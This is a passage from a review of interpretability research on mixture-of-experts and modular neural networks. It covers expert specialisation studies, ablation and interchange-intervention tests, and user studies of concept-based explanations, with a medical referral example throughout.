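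Lou and colleagues explain that a programming task also involves ordinary language and step-by-step reasoning, so individual tokens benefit from different kinds of expertise. In such a model, the code expert never determines an output alone. The specialists also each had only 10 billion tokens of separate training, so the long joint training may have changed what their experts do.

The shared layers also contribute to every decision. If the patient's notes mention kidney disease but attention does not carry this information to the point where the model writes the dose, the medical expert cannot take it into account. The error would then lie outside the medical expert, but the routing record would look the same as if the expert had made it.

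In a model like FlexOlmo, if a hospital trained the medical expert on its own records and the rest of the model learned from other data, then anything learned from those records can affect the model's answers only through that expert. A high routing weight for the medical expert still doesn't show that a recommended dose depended on the records, because the public expert may have learned the usual dose from the web. The hospital can delete the medical expert and repeat the question. If the model then recommends a different dose, the original recommendation depended on that expert, but a doctor still wouldn't know which fact from the records mattered or whether the model had applied it correctly.

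## Whether experts divide their work by subject

Calling a block of weights "the medical expert" assumes that the block handles only medicine and that no other block handles it. When developers train a mixture of experts as a whole, they decide which weights belong to each expert, but not what each expert learns. Researchers have tested how often an expert matches a single subject or subtask, first in small networks with known subtasks and then in large language models.

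### Small networks with known subtasks

Researchers can most easily tell whether experts divide their work by subject when they write the subtasks themselves. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) generated data from a known set of rules, so the ideal division of labour was clear in advance. It compared ordinary modular networks, trained end to end on the final task, with a version whose modules matched the rules perfectly. The perfect division gave better results, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary networks fell well short of that division, and their modules specialised less well as the number of rules grew. A third version received the information that identifies the rule, but its modules were only marginally more specialised than those of the ordinary networks.

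Networks without built-in modules aren't neatly organised either. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás and others, 2020) used masks that switch individual weights on or off to locate the weights each subtask needs. It found that these networks tend not to reuse a part for similar subtasks.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, asked whether a trained classifier can be split into parts at all. For each possible answer, they searched the network for a smaller part that recognises that answer, switching off half of the units and leaving the remaining weights unchanged. They then recombined the parts by taking the answer with the highest score. A split passed if it met three conditions:

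- The recombined parts disagreed with the original network on at most 10% of borderline inputs, where the original was least decided.
- No two parts overlapped by more than 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical.
- Each part left out at least 30% of the network.

A small language model that sorts texts into 14 categories passed, with 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.36. The same model failed when trained to sort news into four categories, because disagreement rose to 21.3%. Two image classifiers also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that language networks largely allow such splits and vision networks often do not, but they tested only two language tasks, and the model passed one of them.

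A comparison with a standard pruning method shows why the second condition matters. The pruned parts disagreed with the original on only 1% of borderline inputs, but their overlap was 0.99. The 14 parts were nearly identical, yet each would have been given its own name.

### A core of experts for every subject

A mixture of experts at least has visible boundaries between its parts. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three such language models: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine areas, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and law and business. For each area and layer, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert and listed the experts with the highest averages.

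They compared two areas' lists, A and B, by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two lists of eight experts share seven, J is 7/9, or 0.78. If experts divided their work by subject, J would be near zero. J averaged about 0.87 in all three models.

In the layers examined most closely, a core of two to five experts ranked near the top for almost every subject area. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts that the router can choose received 70.5% of the routing weight. This core formed even though the model also has two experts that process every token, which its developers added so that the others could specialise.

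Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" reliably activated core experts in several areas. Chemical symbols and biomedical terms went to different experts depending on the context. If this pattern holds generally, the expert with the highest weight on a medical question will often be one that handles grammar and the form of the question.

Blocking the core experts in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the model's correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and in more than a third of cases it gave no answer. The core is clearly important, but Wang, Xu and colleagues did not block other experts with similar weights for comparison, so the drop in accuracy may simply reflect how much of the layer's usual output was lost.

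Their measurements may also overstate sharing, because by default they recorded the routing at the last token of each question, when the model is about to give its answer whatever the subject. Routing at that point is likely to be more uniform than in the middle of a sentence about enzymes. The core's membership also depends on how many experts are active. When they reduced that number in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the original core remained.

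### One narrow task or many unrelated ones

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts are easy to describe, even if they don't correspond to subjects. They first tested 12 models, some with experts and some with ordinary layers, by training probes to detect 58 concepts using only a few neurons. The concepts came from grammar, computer code, natural language and the typesetting language LaTeX. In the expert models, probes using one neuron often performed almost as well as probes using many. One-neuron probes did much worse in the ordinary models. Individual neurons represented concepts most clearly in models that activate a smaller share of their experts.

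This comparison somewhat favours the expert models. Herbst and colleagues used the best expert in the best layer for each concept, so a model with many experts had more chances to do well. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. Still, OLMoE did better than an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven times as many weights per token, so the number of weights in use doesn't explain the result.

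They then labelled whole experts. For each one, they collected the 20 passages in which it changed the model's hidden vectors most, as measured by

max over tokens x of gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

which is the routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from these passages. Another then used the label to tell new passages in which the expert was active from passages in which other experts were. Most labels had an F₁ score above 0.8.

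The labels mostly describe small operations. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine". A few experts resemble subject specialists, including one that handles patents and legal documents and one in Qwen3 that responds to the administrative geography of Iran. To check that the labels describe real effects, Herbst and colleagues wrote new test sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router selected it 20% of the time.

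Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and scored how far each expert's preferred output words differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers take as strong evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But the labels are better evidence, because merging clusters can never increase this kind of score, so more clusters tend to give a higher score whatever the experts do.

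Lasy and colleagues reached a different view by studying what predicts whether the router will select a given expert. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each expert in one late layer of OLMoE and one late layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and had a language model describe each feature. They then sorted all the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

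An expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 clusters on average in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 expected for features drawn at random. Lasy and colleagues compare their results with the single cluster they say specialisation by subject would predict. That standard is severe, because with only 50 clusters for all kinds of text, even a purely medical expert could have features in separate clusters for drugs, anatomy and hospital administration. The comparison with random features is more informative and suggests that experts are somewhat coherent but still very mixed. Some respond to combinations that are hard to call a subject, such as instructions in the C programming language with herbs and spices, or medical conditions with electronic components.

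Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations are useful because two subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other.

Lasy and colleagues also tested Herbst and colleagues' labelling method under stricter conditions. In the original test, half of the passages were positive examples, so a judge who always answered "yes" would score 0.67. In the stricter test, only 15% of the passages were positive, which lowers that score to 0.26, and passages had to match the label more closely. Herbst and colleagues' method then scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues' own method, which describes up to 45 features per expert, scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE.

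The two accounts conflict less than these scores suggest, because Herbst and colleagues described an expert's strongest moments, while Lasy and colleagues tried to cover every token the router sends to it. An expert can have its largest effect when closing brackets and still process many other tokens. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, labels based on the strongest moments were so narrow that they scored zero on the broader test. A short label can therefore correctly describe what an expert does best and still give the wrong reason for its activity on a particular input.

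### Looking inside the experts

The subject of a text clearly affects which neurons contribute most to each layer's output. Zhou and colleagues identified these neurons in six models, using text from mathematics, medicine, code, Chinese and general chat. When they selected the top 6.25% of neurons, two samples from the same area shared 58% to 74% of them, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different areas and about 6% expected by chance.

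The division by subject only partly follows the boundaries between experts. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons identified with only one subject area. For a given area, 13% to 23% of experts had an unusually large share of these neurons, and together those experts contained 66% to 83% of them. The same experts also contained neurons for other areas. They received a larger share of the routing for new text from the matching area than for other text, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model.

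This helps explain how routing can follow a subject to some extent even though no expert is dedicated to it. But some of the apparent division by subject may be due to format. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same topic shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. The "medical neurons" that researchers find with exam questions may therefore differ considerably from the ones a model uses to write a discharge letter.

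All four teams studied a version of OLMoE, so the choice of model doesn't explain their differences. They agree that experts in a jointly trained model rarely specialize in one subject. They disagree about how much subjects affect routing, mainly because they measured different things. Average weights at the end of an exam question show a common core, while neurons measured over whole texts show what varies around it. The disagreement about labels matters more to anyone who wants to use the routing record as an explanation. If Herbst and colleagues are right, developers could rename experts by operation, and the record would become a list of small steps such as closing a bracket. If Lasy and colleagues are right, even an accurate name would be a long list of alternatives, and the record wouldn't show which one applied. Lasy and colleagues tested all kinds of routed text, which favors their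 reading because an auditor can't choose only the moments when an expert is most active.

### Giving each document its own pool of experts

Load balancing may be part of the reason experts mix subjects. Lasy and colleagues point out that a small batch of training text covers only a few subjects. If training rewards equal use of all the experts within each batch, the router has to spread each subject over many of them.

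Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed both the balancing and the routing. Their model has 14 billion weights, of which about one billion are active for each token. Each layer has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one that always runs. During training, the router first chooses a pool of experts for the whole document, and each token then chooses its eight experts from that pool. The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest average probability over the document's T tokens:

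D = Top-d of (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

Here pₜ is the router's list of probabilities for token t. Suppose each token uses two of three experts, and a document has two tokens with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Without a pool, the first token would use experts 1 and 2. The average probabilities are 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25, so a pool of two contains experts 1 and 3, and both tokens must use those. Documents on similar subjects tend to get similar pools, so groups of experts come to specialise without anyone labelling the subjects. Wang, Bhagia and Min varied the pool size at random and balanced the load over many documents at once, so that different documents could use different experts.

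They then tested the model with most of its experts deleted. For each exam subject, they used a few example questions to find the most active experts and kept only those. The table gives the approximate drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data.

| Share of experts kept | EMO | Ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 15 |

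The full models score about 42% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so a drop of 15 points leaves the ordinary mixture barely above guessing. The groups of experts in EMO can work alone. A more sophisticated way of choosing experts did not restore the ordinary mixture's score, which suggests that it has no such groups.

With all experts available, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the ordinary mixture on four of five sets of benchmarks, and slightly above it on MMLU.

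Wang, Bhagia and Min also grouped tokens by their routing and had an AI model name the groups. The names included "prepositions" and "definite articles" for the ordinary mixture, and "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections" for EMO. The researchers propose that a developer could watch for mismatches, such as a mathematics question that strongly activates experts for creative writing, but have not tested this.

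In EMO, a subject corresponds to a group of experts, and someone has to use examples to find that group. The deletion test also shows only that the group is sufficient for its subject. Other subjects may need the same experts, and experts outside the group can still contribute when the full model runs.

### Marking out subjects in an ordinary network

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) creates subject modules in language models that have no experts or router. It divides each layer's weights into small groups, such as one attention head or a block of neurons, and uses training text labeled by subject. When several subjects would change a group's weights in similar directions, it assigns most of that group to a shared module. When one subject would change the weights strongly and in its own direction, it assigns the group mainly to that subject's module and trains it mainly on that subject's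 text.

Meng and colleagues removed one module at a time and measured how much the model's prediction error rose on that module's own subject and on the others. They did not run any module alone. For comparison, they trained models with random assignments.

| Model size (weights) | CORTEX, own subject | CORTEX, others | Random, own subject | Random, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
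| 8 billion | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| 32 billion | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

The smallest model learned artificial tasks such as copying and adding, and the other two learned from general text, code, mathematics, biomedicine, law and reasoning problems. In all three, the damage was highly selective but fairly small. In the eight-billion-weight model, the rise of 0.156 multiplied perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next word, by e^0.156, or about 1.17, in the affected subject. The model evidently kept most of its ability in that subject, either in the shared module or in the weights of other modules.

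Biomedical text therefore has an unusually large effect in the biomedical module, but that module does not contain all the biomedical knowledge. The design also leaves no routing record, because every module runs on every input. To find out whether the biomedical module mattered for one answer, a developer would have to remove it and run the model again.

The shared module seems to help the others specialise, because without it they also have to handle the common operations. When Meng and colleagues left it out of the smallest model, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.6%, and removing another module had a less selective effect for all six tasks.

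### Modules that look specialised but cannot work alone

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* studied a simpler case, small image classifiers with 100 classes. It divided one layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, the network keeps the module with the strongest response and sets the other three to zero. Training also encourages the network to favour one module clearly for each image and to use all four equally overall. Neither of these two goals involves the class labels.

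Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The choice of module carried 0.65 nats of information about the class, compared with 0.04 in the ordinary network and a maximum of 1.39 for four modules. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

A control experiment provides the most useful evidence about specialisation. The researchers trained another network with the same two pressures but left all four modules on. Its modules also came to favour particular classes, and so looked specialised. But when the researchers kept only the favoured module for each image, accuracy fell, because the modules had learned to rely on one another. A module's preference for a subject is therefore poor evidence that it can handle that subject on its own.

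Removing modules gave less clear results. Removing the module that a class uses most should reduce accuracy more for that class than for others. In the divided layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 points for the module's own classes and 11.4 for the rest, a gap of 11.0. However, the ordinary network had a gap of 10.6 when the researchers divided its neurons into four arbitrary blocks. In the next layer, the gap was 18.2 for the modular network and 6.8 for the ordinary one, which is a real difference. A removal test needs this kind of baseline because even an arbitrary block can appear specialised if an analyst first matches each class to the block that responds most to it.

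### What separate training adds

Joint training can therefore produce groups of weights that favour a subject and, in EMO's case, handle it almost alone. Wang, Bhagia and Min prefer this to training experts separately, because subject labels can be ambiguous and a fixed list of subjects may not suit later uses. Their argument is strong when the goal is to save memory.

Separate training helps explain decisions in a way that none of these methods does, because developers know which data each expert learned from. In FlexOlmo, a hospital's records change only the weights of that hospital's expert, so the expert's name identifies its training data. In EMO, a document can change any expert that the router puts in its pool. Analysts have to work out after training what each group of experts is for, and the name they give it is an interpretation that could be wrong.

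Separate training also prevents experts from becoming dependent on each other, as the image modules did. A developer can test each FlexOlmo expert together with only the public expert, and the answers that expert gets right in the test cannot depend on another owner's expert.

But separate training divides experts by collection of data, and these collections rarely match subjects. Hospital records contain arithmetic, dates, billing codes and a lot of ordinary English, and an expert that trains on them learns from all of it. The mathematics experts in Branch-Train-MiX and BAR both picked up other skills, which is consistent with this. The four analyses of language models examined only experts that had trained together, so we can't tell from them how mixed a separately trained expert would be. It would probably be more coherent than the expert for herbs and C code, but a developer would have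 to run the same tests to find out.

The advantage also depends on whether developers keep training the experts after joining them. Zhou and colleagues compared saved copies of OLMoE from different points in its initial training. The ranking of experts by importance barely changed from one copy to the next, with a median correlation of 0.99, while the ranking of neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.94. These changes added up, and the correlation for neurons between the first and last copies was only 0.34. In many cases the neurons changed even though the router was sending almost the same share of tokens to each expert. If developers continue to train separately built experts together, as in Branch-Train-MiX and DivMoE, the experts could change internally in the same way with little change in routing, which freezing the experts prevents.

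## How to test whether the modular account explains a decision

A doctor who knows a specialist's training data knows where its knowledge came from, but not why the system called one patient's case urgent. The modular account of this decision is that the specialist found fluid and the host responded to that finding. Even if the specialist handles only its own subject and its message carries no hidden information, the account explains the decision only if the decision depended on the message and a person can use the account. Developers can test the first condition by experimenting on the system, but testing the second requires experiments with people.

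### Changing the message

Suppose a specialist s sends the message m = s(x) to a host g, which also receives the input x. To find out whether the host relies on the message, a developer substitutes another message m′, leaves x alone, and measures

effect = g(m, x) − g(m′, x)

If the host gives "urgent" a probability of 0.90 with the real message and 0.30 with the substitute, the effect is 0.60. If a system outputs only a category, the developer can count how often the substitution changes the answer across many patients.

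The developer can choose m′ in several ways. In an ablation, the developer removes the message, usually by replacing it with zeros or an average. In a replacement, m′ is the specialist's message for another input. In an edit, the developer changes one item in the message and keeps the rest, as a radiologist does when correcting a concept. In a strict bottleneck like that of Koh and colleagues, replacing the whole message always produces the answer for the other input, so only edits to single items are informative. When the host has a bypass, replacing the whole message is informative too.

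### A correct report with no influence

Take a host that receives a yes-or-no report of fluid together with the scan, and that learned during training to detect fluid in the scan by itself. Let m be the specialist's report and b the host's own reading, each 1 for fluid and 0 for none. The host computes

score = 0.2m + 4b − 2

and converts the score to a probability in the usual way. Patient A has fluid and patient B does not.

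| Report from | Scan from | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Patient A | 0.90 |
| Patient B | Patient A | 0.88 |
| Patient A | Patient B | 0.14 |
| Patient B | Patient B | 0.12 |

The first and last rows show ordinary use, where the specialist and the host are both right about each patient. Over thousands of similar patients, the reports and referrals would agree perfectly. But replacing patient A's report with patient B's, while keeping patient A's scan, lowers the probability by only 0.02, and the referral stays urgent. Replacing the scan and keeping the report lowers it by 0.76. A doctor who believes that the specialist's report made the case urgent is therefore mistaken, even though the report and the referral are both correct.

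Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, ran the opposite test on concept models with a bypass. They replaced the bypass's output with a value independent of the input and measured the share of answers that stayed the same. A high share means that the concepts usually determine the answer. With n test inputs, the probability that the measured share is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), so 1,000 inputs give a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

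Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts alone determine the answer. A host therefore does not learn to rely on the readable route just because that route is sufficient. Some hosts are also too simple to work without the bypass. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two can produce it, so a host that only adds up weighted inputs has to get the combination through the bypass.

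Developers can train a host to rely less on its bypass. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches the whole bypass off at random during training. Debot and Marra instead penalise any difference between the answers with and without the bypass, which raised the score more than random switching did in their comparison. On photographs of celebrities, a simple model was 84.75% accurate with this penalty and 84.94% accurate without it. The penalty shifted the model's largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

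### Interchange interventions

Changing a specialist's message can have a large effect on the host's decision even when the account is wrong about how the host uses that message. For example, the host might treat a case as more urgent when the specialist reports less fluid. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a stricter test. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of what the network is supposed to compute, makes the same swap in the model and in the network, and checks that the results match.

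Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, and holds the sum as a hidden vector at a location L. For the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. The researcher now runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the vector at L, and inserts it into the first run. If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In general, with C for the causal model, S for its intermediate sum and N for the network, the test is whether

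C(a, with S taken from a′) = N(a, with L taken from a′)

for every pair of inputs a and a′. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the share of swaps that pass as a graded measure, since real networks seldom pass them all.

The choice of pairs can distort this share. If one patient in ten has fluid, only 18% of randomly chosen pairs will include one patient with fluid and one without. A host that makes no use of the report would still pass the other 82% of swaps, because those swaps should change nothing. Geiger and colleagues therefore focused on pairs for which the causal model predicts a different answer after the swap.

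Researchers applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The language model BERT got 88% of these judgements right, and an older type of network got 46%. For each step in a logical analysis of the sentences, the researchers tried swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group within which every swap worked. For almost every step, BERT had a group of significant size, and the other network's was much smaller.

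They also trained probes to detect one of these steps, the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. The probes found it at nearly every location tested, but the swaps showed that only a few locations held it in a form that affected the answer. Probes of a specialist's hidden vectors may likewise find information that doesn't affect the decision.

Building in a specialist makes interchange tests easier because the developer already knows where the specialist's message enters the host. Geiger and colleagues had to search for the location of each quantity. If the message is a label, the developer also knows what it is supposed to mean. If it is a hidden vector, someone must first find a mapping between the vectors and the quantities in the causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm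 if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Passing the test with such a mapping is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm, so researchers usually allow only linear mappings.

Developers can also train a network to pass this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) swaps internal activations between inputs during training and rewards the output that the causal model predicts. A developer could use the same method to make a host respond to its specialist's reports.

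### Why removing a part can mislead

Some hosts use a message but have a second source for the same information. For example, a host might output "urgent" if either the specialist's report or its own reading of the scan shows fluid. Removing the report for patient A changes nothing, as in the table above. But this host does respond to reports, because adding patient A's report to patient B's scan changes the answer to "urgent". A developer can distinguish this host from the one in the table by swapping messages in both directions, but not by only removing them.

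When part of a large network is disabled, other parts can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation was imperfect and noisy, but enough to hide the importance of a removed component.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are active all along. They studied four language models that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Many later components pushed against the core in the intact model, and pushed less as the researchers weakened its signal. The contribution E of such a component followed a straight line,

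E = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the core's signal and own is what the component contributes when that signal is absent. Normal operation is λ = 1, and λ = −1 is the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

Suppose the core adds 6λ to the score for the right answer, and one later component contributes 1 − 2λ. The intact network (λ = 1) scores 6 − 1 = 5. Without the core's signal (λ = 0), it scores 0 + 1 = 1. The score falls by 4 rather than 6 because the later component no longer subtracts 2 in response to the core. This fall correctly measures how much the answer depended on the core, but it understates the core's direct contribution.

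Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a part's output to zero may not remove its information. If a neuron outputs 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, the neutral value is 2, and zero lies beyond the value for "false", at λ = −2. Similarly, setting a specialist's reported fluid volume to zero gives the host a measurement of no fluid instead of withholding the measurement.

Replacing a message can also put the host in an internal state that never occurs in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such states with three common intervention methods and gave a simple geometric reason. If a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside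 the circle, 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses.

Swapping a fluid report creates a mismatch of this kind. The report and the scan are each ordinary, but a host with a bypass may never have received a scan showing a lot of fluid together with a report of no fluid. If the answer changes, the host may be reacting to this contradiction. Swapping reports between two patients who are similar in most other ways reduces the mismatch, but the scan and the report still disagree about the fluid.

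Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to measure how misleading they can be. The pathways were inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so any intervention that worked through them gave a false picture of the model. The researchers tested one method of searching for effective interventions on a task of choosing "he" or "she". For the three types of pathway that appeared as abnormal activity in single neurons, 81% to 100% of the method's successes worked mostly through the planted pathways. Checking how far the altered vector was from natural ones did not identify these cases. Holding later neurons within their normal ranges and measuring how much of the decision disappeared worked better, but this check was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

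In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In one restricted search on Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30%. Ordinary swaps are therefore probably fairly safe, but developers should be more suspicious of interventions found by automated search.

### Whether people can use the explanation

Usefulness is harder to measure because people can feel that they understand a system when they don't. DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ended in 2021, had about 12,700 participants in its user studies. The programme also partly funded *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018), an early test of modular networks.

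Their network answers questions about images of simple objects by choosing a module for each step. They trained one version with expert examples of which modules to use, and another without. For comparison, they used MAC, which also works in steps and highlights parts of the image and question at each step, but has no separate modules. People rated how clearly they could follow the steps, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In a separate test, people saw the steps without the final answer and predicted whether the network would get the question right. Half of its answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

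| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions (95% interval) | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, expert examples | 3.47 | 54.5% (± 6.9) | 96.5% |
| Modules, no expert examples | 3.33 | 62.5% (± 6.7) | 93.0% |
| MAC, no modules | 2.46 | 56.5% (± 6.9) | 98.9% |

People found both modular networks much clearer than MAC. But only the version trained without expert examples let them predict failures reliably better than chance, and the interval for its prediction score overlaps with MAC's. The version trained with expert examples had the highest clarity rating and the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to imitate the experts' layouts without solving the problems that way. If so, its neat steps gave people a false picture of how the network worked, which a clarity rating cannot detect.

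Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the effects of transparency in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. In nearly every case everyone saw the same prediction, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

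People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-fact formula as a black box. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the flat was unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from noticing this themselves.

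A specialist's report may be easier to use than a list of weights, because a person can compare it with the case. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and the other sorted photographs into two species of sparrow. The models used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and the host was trained separately from the concept detector. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

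| Help given | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts alongside the model's answer did not improve their accuracy by a statistically significant amount in either task overall. The benefit was clearer on emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. On sparrows, people who edited at least one concept were right 86% of the time, significantly better than the 79% for those who saw only the answer. In both studies, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with, though leaving out the others made no difference to the result for emails.

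People mostly edited concepts that the model had wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of these and 5% of the concepts it had right. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, so these results are close to a best case. The researchers conclude that concepts help most when people find the task hard, can easily check the concepts, and make the effort to interact with them.

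Experts may gain less from editing a model's concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 people with training in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions from ten images. Those who edited the model's concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not, but the study was large enough to detect only a large difference. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Showing them the model's concepts improved their play. Letting them edit the concepts had no significant further benefit, but it made them agree with the model more, sometimes when it was wrong.

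### Whether an opaque specialist only moves the question

A sceptic can object that none of this explains very much if the specialist is a deep network, because the unexplained step has only moved from the host to the specialist. The answer to "why urgent?" is then "because another network detected fluid", and nobody can say how that network detected it.

The usual reply is that a part with a stated job can be checked separately. Ophthalmologists can compare a tissue map with outlines they drew themselves, but they have no such reference for a middle layer of an end-to-end network. Doctors already rely on blood tests without following the chemistry, because laboratories have checked the results against known samples. An explanation that stops at a validated measurement can be good enough for choosing a treatment, and a doctor who doubts a measurement can look at the scan.

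Validating a specialist helps if people can check its output, but not if it sends hidden vectors. Even when the output is readable, how much validation helps depends on what it covered. For example, De Fauw and colleagues' tissue mapper was accurate on one make of scanner and failed on another.

High accuracy can also be misleading if the test labels are poor. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a specialist could score 100% by recognising the species and looking up its usual attributes, without detecting any of them in the photograph. These labels match what annotators recorded for the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A specialist that reports only what is visible would therefore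 score lower than one that guesses from the species.

Saralajew and colleagues covered the part of the bird that a concept describes and checked whether the concept's score changed. In one popular type of model, the score barely changed. They also built specialists that compute each score from a small patch of the image, which shows where the evidence came from. Some of these specialists used the bird's head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. A developer validating a specialist therefore has to test what evidence it responds to as well as how often it is right.

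### Sound parts in a faulty whole

Checking each part separately can miss faults in how the parts work together. For example, Waibel and colleagues' two speech networks were each reliable on the consonants they were trained on, but were often wrong when combined by taking the stronger output.

A host can also learn its own meaning for a specialist's report. Saralajew and colleagues warn that this can keep a person's corrections from working as intended, much as leakage does. They did not test corrections, but Furby and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Participants' edits often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's answers mostly did not improve. In the skin study, only 14 of 93 edits changed the model's answer.

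The specialist and the host may also define a finding differently. Suppose a tissue specialist reports fluid only above 0.05 cubic millimetres, because its developers considered smaller measurements unreliable. The host's developers trained and tested the host on doctors' notes, which record any visible fluid. Each part could pass its own test perfectly. But if 40 of the next 1,000 patients have smaller amounts of fluid that need urgent treatment, the specialist will report "no fluid" for all 40 and the host will not refer them urgently. The explanation on the screen will accurately describe how the system reached each decision, and a doctor who knows the specialist's test results will have little reason to doubt it.

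Testing the assembled system on ordinary patients would show that it misses some urgent cases. To find the cause, someone would have to compare those patients' reports with their scans and notice that the two teams had used the word "fluid" differently.
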